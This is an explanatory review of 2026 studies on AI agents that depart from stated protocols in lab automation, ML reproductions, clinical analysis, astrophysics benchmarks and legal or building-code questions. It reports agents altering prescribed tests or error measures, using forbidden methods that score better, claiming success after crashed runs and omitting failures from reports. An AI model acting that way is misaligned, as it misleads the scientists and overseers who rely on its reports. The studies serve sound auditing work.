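Such choices can still spoil an experiment. A balance that shows 0.02 g when empty adds 0.02 g to every weight. The researchers counted all ten weighing trials as correct, so their success rate doesn't reflect this assumption. They also gave the agent a tool for asking the scientist questions. When tested with this tool, the agent noticed that the crystallization request had no objectives and asked for them. The tool helps only with conditions the scientist left open, because an agent that misreads a stated number of washes has no reason to ask about it.

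### One wash fewer

In an example from the June 2026 ELISA study, the first translation got the protocol's incubation time and wash count wrong and left out the stop solution, which halts the colour reaction before the robot reads the plate. The second model caught all three errors, and the next attempt passed. Choi and colleagues don't report the incorrect values, so it's unclear whether the first model used typical ones or just made mistakes.

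A wrong wash count can cause large errors in the results. Washing removes enzyme that hasn't attached to the captured protein. If 15 µL of old liquid stays in the well and mixes with 300 µL of fresh buffer, each wash leaves about 5% of this unbound enzyme behind.

- After four washes, 0.05⁴ remains, or 6.25 parts per million.
- After three washes, 0.05³ remains, or 125 parts per million.

One wash fewer therefore leaves twenty times as much leftover enzyme. In a weak sample, perhaps 100 parts per million of the enzyme is attached to the protein. The leftover enzyme then adds 6% to the signal after four washes and 125% after three, so after three washes it produces more than half of the colour. In a strong sample, with 1% of the enzyme attached, the extra signal after three washes is only 1.25%. Subtracting the average colour of blank wells would help, but the leftover amount also varies from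 well to well.

The robot's log would show three completed washes and no failed commands. To find the error from the log, someone would have to compare the number of washes with the manual.

### How much a second model helps

Choi and colleagues tested seven models as translators and three as checkers on 30 ELISA manuals. Their accuracy score is the share of correct values and commands, with a deduction for invented steps. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker.

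| Translating model | Accuracy before checking | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.931 | about 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick | about 0.4 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 0.35–0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.069 | about 0.13 |

Accuracy hardly changed when GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick was the checker, because both approved translations too readily. Using a different model is therefore not enough by itself, since GPT-5, which comes from another developer, didn't improve the Llama models' translations.

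Claude also approved some bad translations. It eventually passed about 40% of GPT-4.1-nano's translations, whose average accuracy was about 0.13. Even if every rejected translation scored zero, the approved ones averaged at most about 0.33. For this task, the choice of translator mattered more than the checker, since GPT-5 made almost no errors even before any checking.

A stated number can also get lost when several agents review each other's work. Hsu and colleagues asked five models for a protocol for PCR, which copies DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. The detailed version of the request specified the reagent volumes and called for exactly three heating and cooling steps. Each model worked once alone and once as a team of agents with its own critic. Nine of the ten protocols had the right volumes, but only five had exactly three steps. The instructions also said to leave out the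 melt curve, a common final stage of this kind of PCR. A model that included it anyway would be following the default, but the paper doesn't list the extra or missing steps. The models date from 2025, and GPT-5 got the number of steps right both times.

Hsu and colleagues also ran the robot's movements in a simulation, which detects collisions and missing plates. A protocol written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed, but a researcher noticed that it never peeled the seal off the plate before the optical reading. The simulation doesn't model chemistry or optics, so it only checks whether the robot can make the movements.

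### AEGIS: rules for each kind of assay

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) represents the purpose of an assay as explicit rules. Before the run, a language model checks the robot's code against 22 of these rules. One rule for PCR requires a fresh pipette tip between any sample with DNA and the control well without DNA, because a reused tip can carry DNA into the control.

The researchers tested 24 protocols. They planted one error in each of 13 and took the other 11 from the robot maker's tutorials and library. Two of those 11 already contained an error, a reused tip, which left nine correct protocols.

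| Method | Planted errors found | False alarms on nine correct protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the rules | 13 of 13 | 1 to 3 |
| Language model without the rules | 13 of 13 | 3 to 8 |

The ranges cover five models. The rules didn't change how many planted errors the models found, but they greatly reduced false alarms for most models. Each planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the perfect detection rate applies only to errors that the rules describe.

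AEGIS compares the code with good practice for the assay, not with the scientist's request. Its rules cover contamination, missing or out-of-order steps, and wrong wells or reagents. Code that dispenses 20 µL of sample when the scientist asked for 10 µL could still satisfy every rule.

A second part of AEGIS monitors the pipette through a camera, because a robot can execute the right command and still deliver the wrong volume. In recorded tests it detected 23 of 36 deliberate failures, such as liquid left in the tip, but raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells. It detected all three cases where three quarters of the liquid stayed in the tip, but only one of three where a quarter stayed. In live tests with water, which is hard to see in a clear tip, it missed all five deliberate failures at its default setting.

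### LabCompiler: repair before translation

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) represents a protocol's intent as two graphs. The first records each operation with its materials, quantities and dependencies, along with the sentence it came from. The second breaks these operations into steps, using 26 types of standard action. If 17 wells are occupied, "Add 100 µL of dye to every occupied well" is one operation in the first graph and 17 transfers in the second. If a protocol doesn't give a number, the first graph leaves it blank instead of filling in a default.

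Before it builds the graphs, the system looks for errors in the protocol and repairs them. The researchers tested this stage on 2,000 protocols with planted errors and 259 with real ones. Experts had found the real errors in protocols by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. The planted errors were wrong values or reagents, deleted steps, contradictions between steps, and vague instructions. The repair score runs from 0 to 100, with half credit for a partly correct repair.

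| System | Planted errors: type identified | Planted errors: repair score | Real errors: type identified | Real errors: repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 50.8% | 35.9 | 43.6% | 39.5 |
| LabCompiler with the same model | 66.9% | 46.9 | 54.4% | 45.8 |
| LabCompiler with lessons from 400 earlier cases | 77.6% | 54.0 | 76.8% | 55.5 |

The percentages show how often a system named the right type of error. Every protocol in the test contained an error, so the study didn't measure whether a system can tell a faulty protocol from a sound one, or how often it raises false alarms. A false alarm matters more in LabCompiler than in AEGIS because LabCompiler changes the protocol, while AEGIS reports a problem or pauses the robot.

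### When the unusual step is intentional

In one of LabCompiler's examples, a planted error changes "incubate at 37 °C" to "incubate at 4 °C". Some experiments use 4 °C on purpose. Cells actively take in particles at 37 °C, but at 4 °C the particles mostly stick to the surface, so a biologist who wants to separate the two effects incubates one batch at each temperature. If a repair tool changes 4 °C to 37 °C, both batches run at 37 °C and give the same result, and the biologist may conclude that the cells take in nothing.

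One AEGIS rule can also conflict with a deliberate choice. In a Bradford assay, which measures total protein, the rule is that the robot should dispense the reference solutions from weakest to strongest to limit carryover. A researcher who wants to measure carryover might reverse the order. AEGIS would flag the reversed order and the researcher could ignore the warning, but a tool that corrected the order would remove the effect under study.

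The system Li and colleagues built has several safeguards. It compares each repair with the original, is designed to change as little as possible, and leaves some ambiguities for a person to settle. It also takes the goal of the experiment as an input, which could explain why the protocol specifies 4 °C. But the comparison protects only content the system classifies as valid, and it may classify an intentional 4 °C as a defect. The system records every accepted change with its reason, so the substitution would go undisclosed only if the biologist never received that record.

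Nobody appears to have tested how often such tools undo intentional departures from standard practice. There is indirect evidence that they could:

- **Flagging valid protocols.** Without the AEGIS rules, GPT-4o raised a false alarm on eight of the nine correct protocols. A repair tool that acted on those warnings would have rewritten nearly all of them.
- **Changing correct steps.** During repeated revision, some of the Claude and Gemini models in the study by Hsu and colleagues altered actions that had been right.
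- **Adding steps.** PNNL's translation agent, AutoLabs, checks its own protocols. According to R&D World, checks without specific guidance are better at catching wrong chemical amounts but can add redundant water.
- **Removing steps.** The code checker in *BioMARS* (2025), a robotic system for biology, deletes instructions it judges superfluous. A deliberate extra wash could look superfluous.

*Correction and Corruption* (2026) measured the trade-off on 500 arithmetic problems. When Llama 3.2 was shown worked solutions by a Mistral model, it corrected 32 wrong answers and made 114 correct ones wrong. With the roles reversed, the Mistral model corrected 263 and made 10 wrong. Whether a correction step helps therefore depends heavily on which model does the correcting and how good the original solutions were. However, arithmetic problems have one right answer, whereas a setting such as 4 °C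 can be a mistake in one protocol and essential to another.

A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could take sound protocols, add to each an unusual condition that serves a stated purpose, and count how often the tool changes that condition.

### What physical experiments have shown

No public report appears to describe a wet-lab run in which an agent replaced a non-standard step with the usual one. The documented cases of changed protocols come from computational studies, where others can inspect the code.

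This is weak evidence that agents don't replace specified conditions with standard ones in laboratories. Few studies include a physical run, although ProtoPilot, a system by Jiang and colleagues (2026), was also tested experimentally. The robot runs by Hsu and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues used PCR and a Bradford assay, both routine methods. In a routine experiment, an agent that uses standard conditions instead of the specified ones will usually still get a good result. Hsu and colleagues found fluorescence in the wells with DNA and none above baseline in the controls, similar to the results when a scientist did the work by hand. That shows the protocol worked, but an unusual protocol would better test whether the agent follows instructions.

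The Bradford run also shows why results need checking even when a robot finishes without errors. Choi and colleagues measured five reference solutions, from 5 to 25 µg/mL, and five serum samples diluted to fall within that range. A straight line through the published reference readings puts the samples between 13 and 16 µg/mL, but their published concentrations are 2.2 to 4.5 µg/mL. These are below the weakest reference solution, and each is 11.2 µg/mL lower than the line predicts. A constant gap could arise if the blank reading was subtracted from one set of measurements and not the other. The robot's log could not have shown this mismatch. Nothing suggests that the agent caused it, and it may only be in the printed table.

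## Replications and data analyses that changed the study protocol

The protocol for replicating a published study or analysing clinical data specifies the data, settings and statistics to use. Researchers who compared agents' code with the protocol have found departures in both kinds of work. Some departures followed a crash or a failed download, and a person might have made the same change and disclosed it. Others saved neither time nor memory, so habit is a more likely cause.

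### Thirty reproductions of machine learning methods

In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 30 runs in which a Claude-based agent tried to reproduce well-known machine learning methods. Each run had a written contract that listed the original paper's claims, datasets, comparison methods and expected results. About 93% of the runs executed successfully, but only 13 passed the audit. The other 17 (56.7%) fell into one or more of five categories of failure.

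| Category | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core method or comparison missing or replaced | 5 | The agent tests the language model BERT on a task of its own choosing |
| Silent change to the protocol | 6 | The agent trains the search model ColBERT without "hard negatives", wrong passages that look right |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | Older image networks beat the newer one that the paper favours |
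| Results under the wrong name | 2 | A results file has "acc" instead of "accuracy" |
| Incomplete run | 16 | Results for a main test dataset are missing |

Unfinished work accounts for much of the 56.7%. In five of the 17 runs, the audit found only missing results or a misnamed file. The other 12 had a problem with the method, protocol or conclusion, but not all of them departed from the request. One of the 12, for example, was included because its image generator's training was unstable.

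Yu and colleagues describe the six silent protocol changes as cuts the agent made to fit its resources, such as reducing the batch size (how many examples the model processes at once) or training for less time. But their notes on the individual runs mostly describe other changes, such as the missing hard negatives, and only one note mentions shorter training. The one contract they publish in full also allows smaller batches and less training, so an agent working under it could have made those cuts without departing from the request.

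The clearest undisclosed substitution is in the run for PPO, a method of learning by trial and error. The agent had to test PPO on continuous control, using simulated robots whose joints can move by any amount, but all nine tests crashed. Its report still claimed success at continuous control, based only on CartPole, a balancing game with two possible moves, left and right.

### How the audit found the changes

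The audit had three checks:

1. A program looked in the results file for the datasets and methods named in the contract.
2. Claude read the agent's report and judged whether it supported the paper's claims.
3. A program searched the code for the components that the contract required.

Software then sorted the failures into categories by looking for phrases. "From scratch", for example, indicated a silent protocol change.

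In the paper's formula, the first check requires both the names and numbers close to the original ones, but the published procedure checks only for the names. The phrase list also contains nothing that would match ColBERT's missing hard negatives, so a person who read the record presumably assigned that label.

Yu and colleagues' percentages are rough. The researchers don't report how well their labels agree with independent human ones, and some of their descriptions conflict. According to their summary table, the agent in one run replaced the text generator with a simple string lookup, but according to the detailed notes, the generator was still there and answered from memory when the document search failed. They also rarely quote the agents' final reports, which makes it hard to confirm that a change was silent.

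### PEGASUS without its pretraining

PEGASUS is a model that writes summaries. Its developers first trained it to write important sentences that had been removed from documents, and this pretraining distinguishes it from similar models. The contract called for a comparison that started from the pretrained model, but the agent couldn't download it.

The agent instead gave the network random starting values and trained it for three passes over 50,000 examples. The resulting model scored 32% below BERT and 55% below BART, although the original paper reported that PEGASUS was better. The comparison now measured how quickly an untrained network learns, so it could neither support nor contradict the claim about pretraining.

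The code check couldn't distinguish a network with random values from a pretrained one, because both have the same components. The first check could have failed the run for a separate problem, since one dataset was missing from the results.

A person with the same failed download might also have run a small experiment from scratch. But an honest report would have said that the pretraining was missing and that the ranking therefore meant little. The failed download explains why the agent changed the protocol, but the agent should still have reported the change.

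An agent can sometimes work within limited resources without changing the protocol. If a batch of 32 images doesn't fit in memory, the agent can process two batches of 16 and combine their gradients before it updates the model. Shrinking each image from 256 × 256 to 64 × 64 pixels would also solve the memory problem, but would discard 15/16 of the pixels. Yu and colleagues designed their system to allow splitting the batch and forbid shrinking the images.

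Limited resources are a less likely explanation for the agent's choice in the BERT run. The contract specified three language tasks, including MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The agent reported only SST-2, a popular test of whether a film review is positive. MRPC has far fewer training examples than SST-2, so the agent could have run it with less compute. The agent plausibly chose SST-2 because it was more familiar, though the audit didn't test this.

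### An exclusion that the agent ignored

The strongest evidence of an agent departing from a protocol without a resource problem comes from clinical data. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The correct results came from an earlier published study and its code. In nine runs the agent wrote and carried out its own analysis plan, and in another nine it followed a plan written by the researchers.

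One question was how soon an eye could read at least 70 letters on a test chart. The study used a Cox model to estimate how much each factor raised or lowered the rate at which eyes reached this goal, expressed as a hazard ratio. In the published analysis, the ratio was 1.434 for every five extra letters an eye could read at the start, meaning a 43% higher rate.

In their plan, the researchers told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the model and explained why. One likely reason is that injections accumulate during treatment, so an eye that takes longer to improve will usually have had more of them. The agent still included the injection count in all eight runs that finished.

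Leaving out a variable makes a model smaller and needs no extra data, so limited resources can't explain why the agent included the injection count. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models follow instructions to include something more reliably than instructions to omit it. The agent may also have followed common practice, since many clinical models include a measure of treatment. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. A footnote in the paper calls the injection count a required variable, but the text repeatedly describes it as excluded, so the footnote is probably a mistake.

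In four of the eight runs, the hazard ratio for starting vision was 12–15% too low. In the other four it was within 1% of the published value, even though those models also included the injection count. The effect of including the count must therefore depend on how the agent entered it, and a hazard ratio close to the published value doesn't show that the agent followed the plan.

The agent also departed from its own plans. One plan excluded the injection count, but the code included it and the hazard ratio fell to 1.329. Another plan treated vision as a continuous measurement in steps of five letters, but the script divided it into categories and crashed. The agent then reported results from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash.

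### Definitions that the plan left open

In seven of the nine runs with its own plan, the agent began the 70-letter analysis with 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. It dropped 184 eyes that fell exactly on a boundary because it used a strict inequality, such as "more than" where the published analysis had "at least". The request described the outcomes only in general terms and did not specify whether to include the boundary. With the researchers' more detailed plan, seven of the eight finished runs had the right number of eyes.

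A result can differ from the reference and still be correct. In five runs, the agent reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter instead of 1.434 per five letters. Since 1.075⁵ is about 1.44, the results are practically the same. In *Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets*, ChatGPT and Claude matched the statistics program Stata in 92.3% of categories, and all the differences came from another valid definition of a quartile. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the lower quartile is 1.5 by Stata's rule and 1.75 by another common one, so a user who needs a particular rule has to state it.

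A model can also lose a written definition when first reading it. *From study design to executable code* tested how well models turn descriptions of medical studies into structured specifications. On 15 studies from outside the research network whose format the tool uses, GPT-5.5 correctly specified the period in which outcomes count for about 13, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for about 14. In the eye study, the agent's plan stated the exclusion correctly, so the agent lost that condition later, when turning the plan into code.

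Wu and colleagues found the departures by comparing each run's results with the published ones and reading the code wherever the numbers differed. A researcher with six years of experience in clinical data analysis did this, and the person who had carried out the original analysis confirmed the findings. Apart from the crashes, the errors produced no warning.

When asked separately, the model recalled the published figures of 5,978 eyes and a hazard ratio of about 1.43. It still reported 5,794 eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.329 from its own runs without noting the discrepancy. A new study would have no published figures to compare against, so a reader would have to find the extra variable in the code.

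### Wrong parameters and wrong computation in CMBAgent

Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, separated wrong settings from errors later in the calculation. They tested CMBAgent, an agent system for astrophysics, on 14 tasks with CAMB. CAMB predicts the pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Each system attempted each task ten times.

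The researchers read the parameters from the code the agent had written, without running it, so they could score the setup even if the program crashed. A second score measured how closely the output curve matched the reference, and the final score was the product of the two.

| System | Final score | Most common result |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | about 0 | The code fails |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 0.15 | The parameters are acceptable but the curve is wrong |
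| CMBAgent with CAMB's documentation | 0.85 | Both are acceptable |

The increase from about 0 to 0.15 came from the agent system, which could run its code and try again. The further increase to 0.85 came from the documentation. The underlying model was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, so current models might do much better without the documentation.

One failure shows why the two scores are useful. By default, CAMB multiplies each value in its output by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, where ℓ is a number that increases as the angular scale gets smaller. The reference solution for one task switched this off with the setting raw_cl=True. CMBAgent usually omitted the setting, even when it had the documentation, so CAMB's default replaced the convention that the task needed. At ℓ = 1,000 the factor is about 160,000, so the curve was far too high even though the cosmological parameters were right. The paper doesn't include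 the wording of this request, so it's unclear whether the user explicitly asked for the convention.

The parameter score can hide a single important omission. It is a weighted average:

score = 1 − (sum of weight × error) / (sum of weights)

Suppose a task sets all ten parameters and its only unusual condition is a curved universe. Curvature has a weight of 1.5 out of a total of 16, so an agent that leaves it at the usual value of zero still scores 1 − 1.5/16 = 0.91. A run counts as having wrong parameters only if it scores below 0.5. Rawat and Flek acknowledge that their weights penalise such errors too little.

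They also tested CMBAgent on longer research tasks. In one, the agent followed its prompt when it estimated the expansion rate of the universe, H₀, from supernova data. They criticise it for doing this without authorisation, but the prompt in their appendix asks for H₀ as one of two free parameters. The agent's failure was not warning the user that these data can't determine H₀ by themselves.

Rawat and Flek attribute the agent's H₀ value of 69.99 ± 0.34 to the range of 50 to 90 that it had allowed. But that range alone would give an uncertainty of about 11.5 rather than 0.34. The distances in the data file probably already assumed a value for H₀, which the agent then recovered.

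### Changed tests in gravitational-wave astronomy

Newer agents also change prescribed methods. *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) tested fifteen agent setups on eight tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy. Each agent had to build a model and measure its accuracy by a prescribed method.

| Requirement | What the agent did | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Test on all 200 waveforms | Tested on 20 or 64 | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 Mini |
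| Use a measure based on squared errors | Used average absolute errors | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 High, GPT-5.3 Codex |
| Weight the comparison of waveforms by detector noise | Left out the weighting | Several |
| Write an explicit formula | Used a learned representation, which the task forbade | Opus 4.8 |

The choice of error measure matters when a few errors are large. Suppose a model predicts ten black hole speeds and is off by 1 km/s for nine of them and by 100 km/s for the tenth. The average absolute error is 10.9 km/s. The root-mean-square error, which squares the errors before averaging and then takes the square root, is 31.6 km/s. An agent that uses the average absolute error can report a much smaller number for the same model.

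The two measures take almost the same computing time, so limited resources don't explain this change. Testing 20 waveforms instead of 200 saves time, but the benchmark set no common limit on time or tokens. Using the forbidden representation could be a habit, since learned models of waveforms are common in the field, or a way to get a better score. It produced a typical mismatch of 0.018, compared with 0.042 for the best model that followed the rule.

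Islam and colleagues recalculated every score on the full data with code that the agents couldn't change, rather than relying on the agents' own tests. Recalculating corrects the reported accuracy of a valid model, but a separate check is needed to detect a model that breaks a rule about its form.

The researchers also searched the agents' logs for 21 phrases that would indicate a negative result. Nine of the thirteen agents they scored had none of these phrases in their logs. This suggests that the agents rarely recorded failures, although a phrase search can miss an admission that is worded differently.

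### Problems that agents noticed but didn't fix

An agent can also notice an odd result and report it anyway. In one run of the eye study, the agent concluded that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time. It called this paradoxical and offered an explanation, but its code had divided patient follow-up into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949. The odd result was a reason to check the code, much like the graphene that covered its copper foil in half a second.

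*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) looked for such failures in 100 research tasks. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted each task, which gave 800 records. The main conclusion is that agents don't reliably check their claims against their findings and revise the claims that fail. The same kinds of failure appeared in all eight combinations.

The study counted failure patterns, such as a report that describes a method the agent never ran. Experts defined 45 patterns, and one record could contain several. The tasks described an open problem without prescribing a method, so most of these failures can't count as departures from a specified protocol. They show whether an agent's report matches the work it did.

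Three experts labelled 50 of the records. Their agreement, corrected for chance, reached 0.85 (1 is perfect), but only after five rounds of refining the definitions. It could be lower for new records. An AI judge labelled all 800 records, and its agreement with the experts on the 50 was 0.75 for individual patterns. It found about 81% of the patterns the experts had marked, and about 15% of the labels it gave were ones the experts had not given. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels for failures of reflection and adaptation, which leave less concrete evidence than a mismatch between code and report. Their main conclusion depends partly on those labels.

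In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), people checked 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run. A reader who only searched the files for the number would therefore usually accept the claim.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a second AI judge assess the integrity of 30 papers that a first AI judge had already assessed. The second passed twice as many papers as the first. An audit that relies on a single AI reviewer, as the one by Yu and colleagues partly does, could therefore report a quite different failure rate with another reviewer.

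## Building codes and laws applied in the wrong version

A building rule or a law can have several correct versions, whereas a research protocol normally has one. The right load factor, door width or tax threshold depends on where the project is, when the relevant events happened and which edition the authorities have adopted. Each version appears in an official document, so looking up a value may not show that it doesn't apply.

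Rules also change often. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. Published text therefore mixes several versions of a rule, and one version may be far more common than the others.

Models often default to US rules when a question is in English. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short questions about public rules, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models used US rules in 74.5% of their answers to questions in English and China's rules in 53.3% of their answers to questions in Chinese. The study didn't test whether models keep to a country that the user names.

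### One beam under two codes

Structural codes require engineers to multiply loads by safety factors before they size a beam. Suppose a beam carries a dead load (its own weight and everything fixed to it) of 20 kN per metre and a live load (people and furniture) of 5 kN per metre. The basic combinations in the European and US codes are:

Eurocode: 1.35 × 20 + 1.5 × 5 = 34.5 kN/m

US: 1.2 × 20 + 1.6 × 5 = 32 kN/m

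Either result looks plausible, and a reader can't tell from its size which code was used. The Eurocode figure is higher here because most of the load is dead load, but the US figure is higher when the live load is more than 1.5 times the dead load. Countries that use the Eurocodes can also adjust them in a national annex. The UK's annex lets engineers use a factor of about 1.25 for the dead load in many cases, which gives 32.5 kN/m, closer to the US result than to the basic Eurocode one.

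Each code also applies its own factor to the beam's strength. For a steel beam in bending, the US code counts only 90% of the calculated strength, while the Eurocode normally counts all of it. Dividing the load by the code's factor gives the calculated strength the beam needs.

| Load factors | Strength factor | Load to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Eurocode | Eurocode (1.0) | 34.5 kN/m |
| US | US (0.9) | 35.6 kN/m |
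| US | Eurocode (1.0) | 32.0 kN/m |
| Eurocode | US (0.9) | 38.3 kN/m |

The US code and the Eurocode nearly agree when an engineer uses each one consistently. If an agent combines US loads with the Eurocode strength factor, the beam can be 7% weaker than the Eurocode requires and 10% weaker than the US code requires. The opposite combination produces a beam that is strong enough but wastes steel, and the calculation still follows neither code.

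### Old disputes decided under new law

The closest controlled evidence comes from Chinese civil law. On 1 January 2021, China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes, including the Contract Law. Courts generally apply the law in force when the events happened, so a court in 2023 may have to apply an old statute to a guarantee signed in 2016.

In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose the right version of the law. They collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half under the old statutes and half under the Civil Code. They gave each model the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and asked which legal provisions apply. They scored the answers against the provisions the court had cited. Each of the nine models was tested on four random samples, each with 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases.

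The score is the number of provisions that the model and the court both cited in the same version, divided by the number that either of them cited. If the court cited three provisions and the model named two of them plus one other, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. A low score can therefore come from choosing the wrong provisions as well as the wrong version.

All nine models scored at least 0.70 on new-law cases and below 0.25 on old-law cases. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors, weighted by case, consisted of citing the Civil Code where an old statute governed. The reverse error made up at most 14%. Newer models did better on the old cases but still had a large gap:

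| Model and reasoning effort | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 0.32 | 0.72 |

When the researchers showed the nine original models a provision's text and asked which of two statutes it came from, the models answered correctly 88–100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on abstract questions about when each version applies, so ignorance of the old law doesn't explain the gap.

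The experiment doesn't show whether stating the date helps, because the researchers didn't compare cases with and without an explicit date. The models already had the facts of each case, and the researchers added a reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the law applies retroactively. The reminder raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6's score at maximum effort rose only from 0.01 to 0.11. A longer reminder that also explained the legal principles raised some models' scores further.

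The researchers tested these reminders only on old-law cases. A model reminded about retroactivity might choose old law more often, even where the Civil Code applies. This is a reasonable concern because, with more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's old-law score rose by 0.29 but its new-law score fell by 0.11. A fair test of a reminder would need both old-law and new-law cases.

The results apply only partly to engineering. An engineer who asks for a calculation under a particular edition has specified the version, while these models had to work it out from the facts. Many of their errors were therefore failures of legal reasoning, not silent substitutions. The models also answered without searching for the law, which an agent could do. The study didn't test which edition of a building code a model would favour. An authority may keep an older edition in force for years after a new one appears, so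 a preference for the newest text would cause errors there too. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusions to Chinese civil law and leave the choice between jurisdictions for later work.

### Using the date to filter the law

German evidence shows errors in both directions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses 312 questions, written with the help of a language model and reviewed by legal experts. They cover six statutes, including the Federal Building Code, which governs land-use planning. In one question, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. The objection is valid, but before 1 January 2025 the law required a signed letter.

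Without any documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of 115 questions about recent changes like this one, but fully met the criterion for applying the right version on only 14%. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can reach the right outcome by applying the wrong rule or by guessing.

The researchers then had software extract the date from each question and give the model only the legal text in force on that date. With this method, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 83% of cases and met the version criterion in about 74%. On 113 questions governed by older law, the method raised Claude Opus 4.5's share of correct outcomes from 35% to about 80%.

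Part of that gain comes from the instructions, which told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if the information was insufficient. But the unaided models received no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions and was right on about 45% of those it answered, still far below 80%.

Web search was a less reliable remedy. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the older-law questions to 64% but slightly lowered ChatGPT-5.2's. With search, the models did much better on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines tend to return the current text.

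A date helps when software uses it to exclude the other versions, but someone still has to decide which date counts. A building project has separate dates for the permit application, the approval and the start of construction, and the transitional rules determine which one matters. A filter that picks the first date in the request could select the wrong edition every time.

Checking the clause number doesn't reveal that the version is wrong, because an amended clause usually keeps its number. In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court rejected a woman's claim to her late sister's social security payment because the law didn't list siblings as heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave a model the current text of the correct section, it answered that the woman could claim the payment. Across 13 models, reading the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points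 out of 10 where the rule had changed, but made no difference where only the wording had changed. Comparing the section numbers the models cited with the court's didn't detect the drop.

### A test on Hong Kong's fire code

*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code for buildings. Each model answered 400 multiple-choice questions twice, once with the Hong Kong code named in the prompt and once without naming a place. Two models ran both with and without extended reasoning, so there were 14 sets of results. Naming the code raised accuracy in 12 of them, but the average gain was only about 2.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for Grok 4, from 83.75% to 90%.

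Models may apply another country's rules more often than this small difference suggests, because many fire rules are similar everywhere and a model can answer correctly from the wrong code. For example, one multiple-choice question asks about an escape route through a locked storeroom, which US rules also generally forbid.

One of the benchmark's 100 open questions has the same weakness. It describes a restaurant for 80 people with an exit door that opens inwards. In Hong Kong, an exit door has to open outwards if it serves more than 30 people. The International Building Code, which most US states use as a model, sets the threshold at 50. The door fails under either rule, so the question can't show which one a model used. If the restaurant were for 40 people, the door would fail only under the Hong Kong rule.

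Tests in medicine and law can check whether a model confuses one jurisdiction's rules with another's. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* uses 30 invented patients for whom US guidelines on medical scans conflict with another country's. *CrossLex* (2026), a benchmark on the law of China, California and Germany, includes wrong answers that confuse the three jurisdictions or swap their rules.

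Architects and fire engineers also rated answers to the open questions from five of the model setups. After the researchers removed 32 questions on which the experts strongly disagreed, average accuracy ranged from 57% to 66%. On the rating scale, answers that cited a real but irrelevant clause scored 80%, while those with invented content scored 30%. The researchers don't report how many answers fell into each category, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from wrong clauses. Citing a real clause that doesn't apply is a fairly minor fault on this scale, although users may find such a clause harder to notice than an invented one.

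### What rule-based checkers catch

Automated compliance checking uses software to compare a digital model of a building with rules that programmers traditionally write by hand. Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, note that these rules are hard to maintain because building codes vary by place and change often. In their system, a language model reads the building code and writes the checks as Python scripts. This makes updates easier, but a language model that works from the wrong edition of the code would write scripts that enforce that edition.

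In a study of automated structural design, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model correct its designs using feedback from fixed code. The model proposes the dimensions of a beam, truss or frame, and a structural analysis program calculates the stresses and deflections. The code compares these with the limits and returns a list of the limits exceeded and by how much. The model then tries again, up to ten times.

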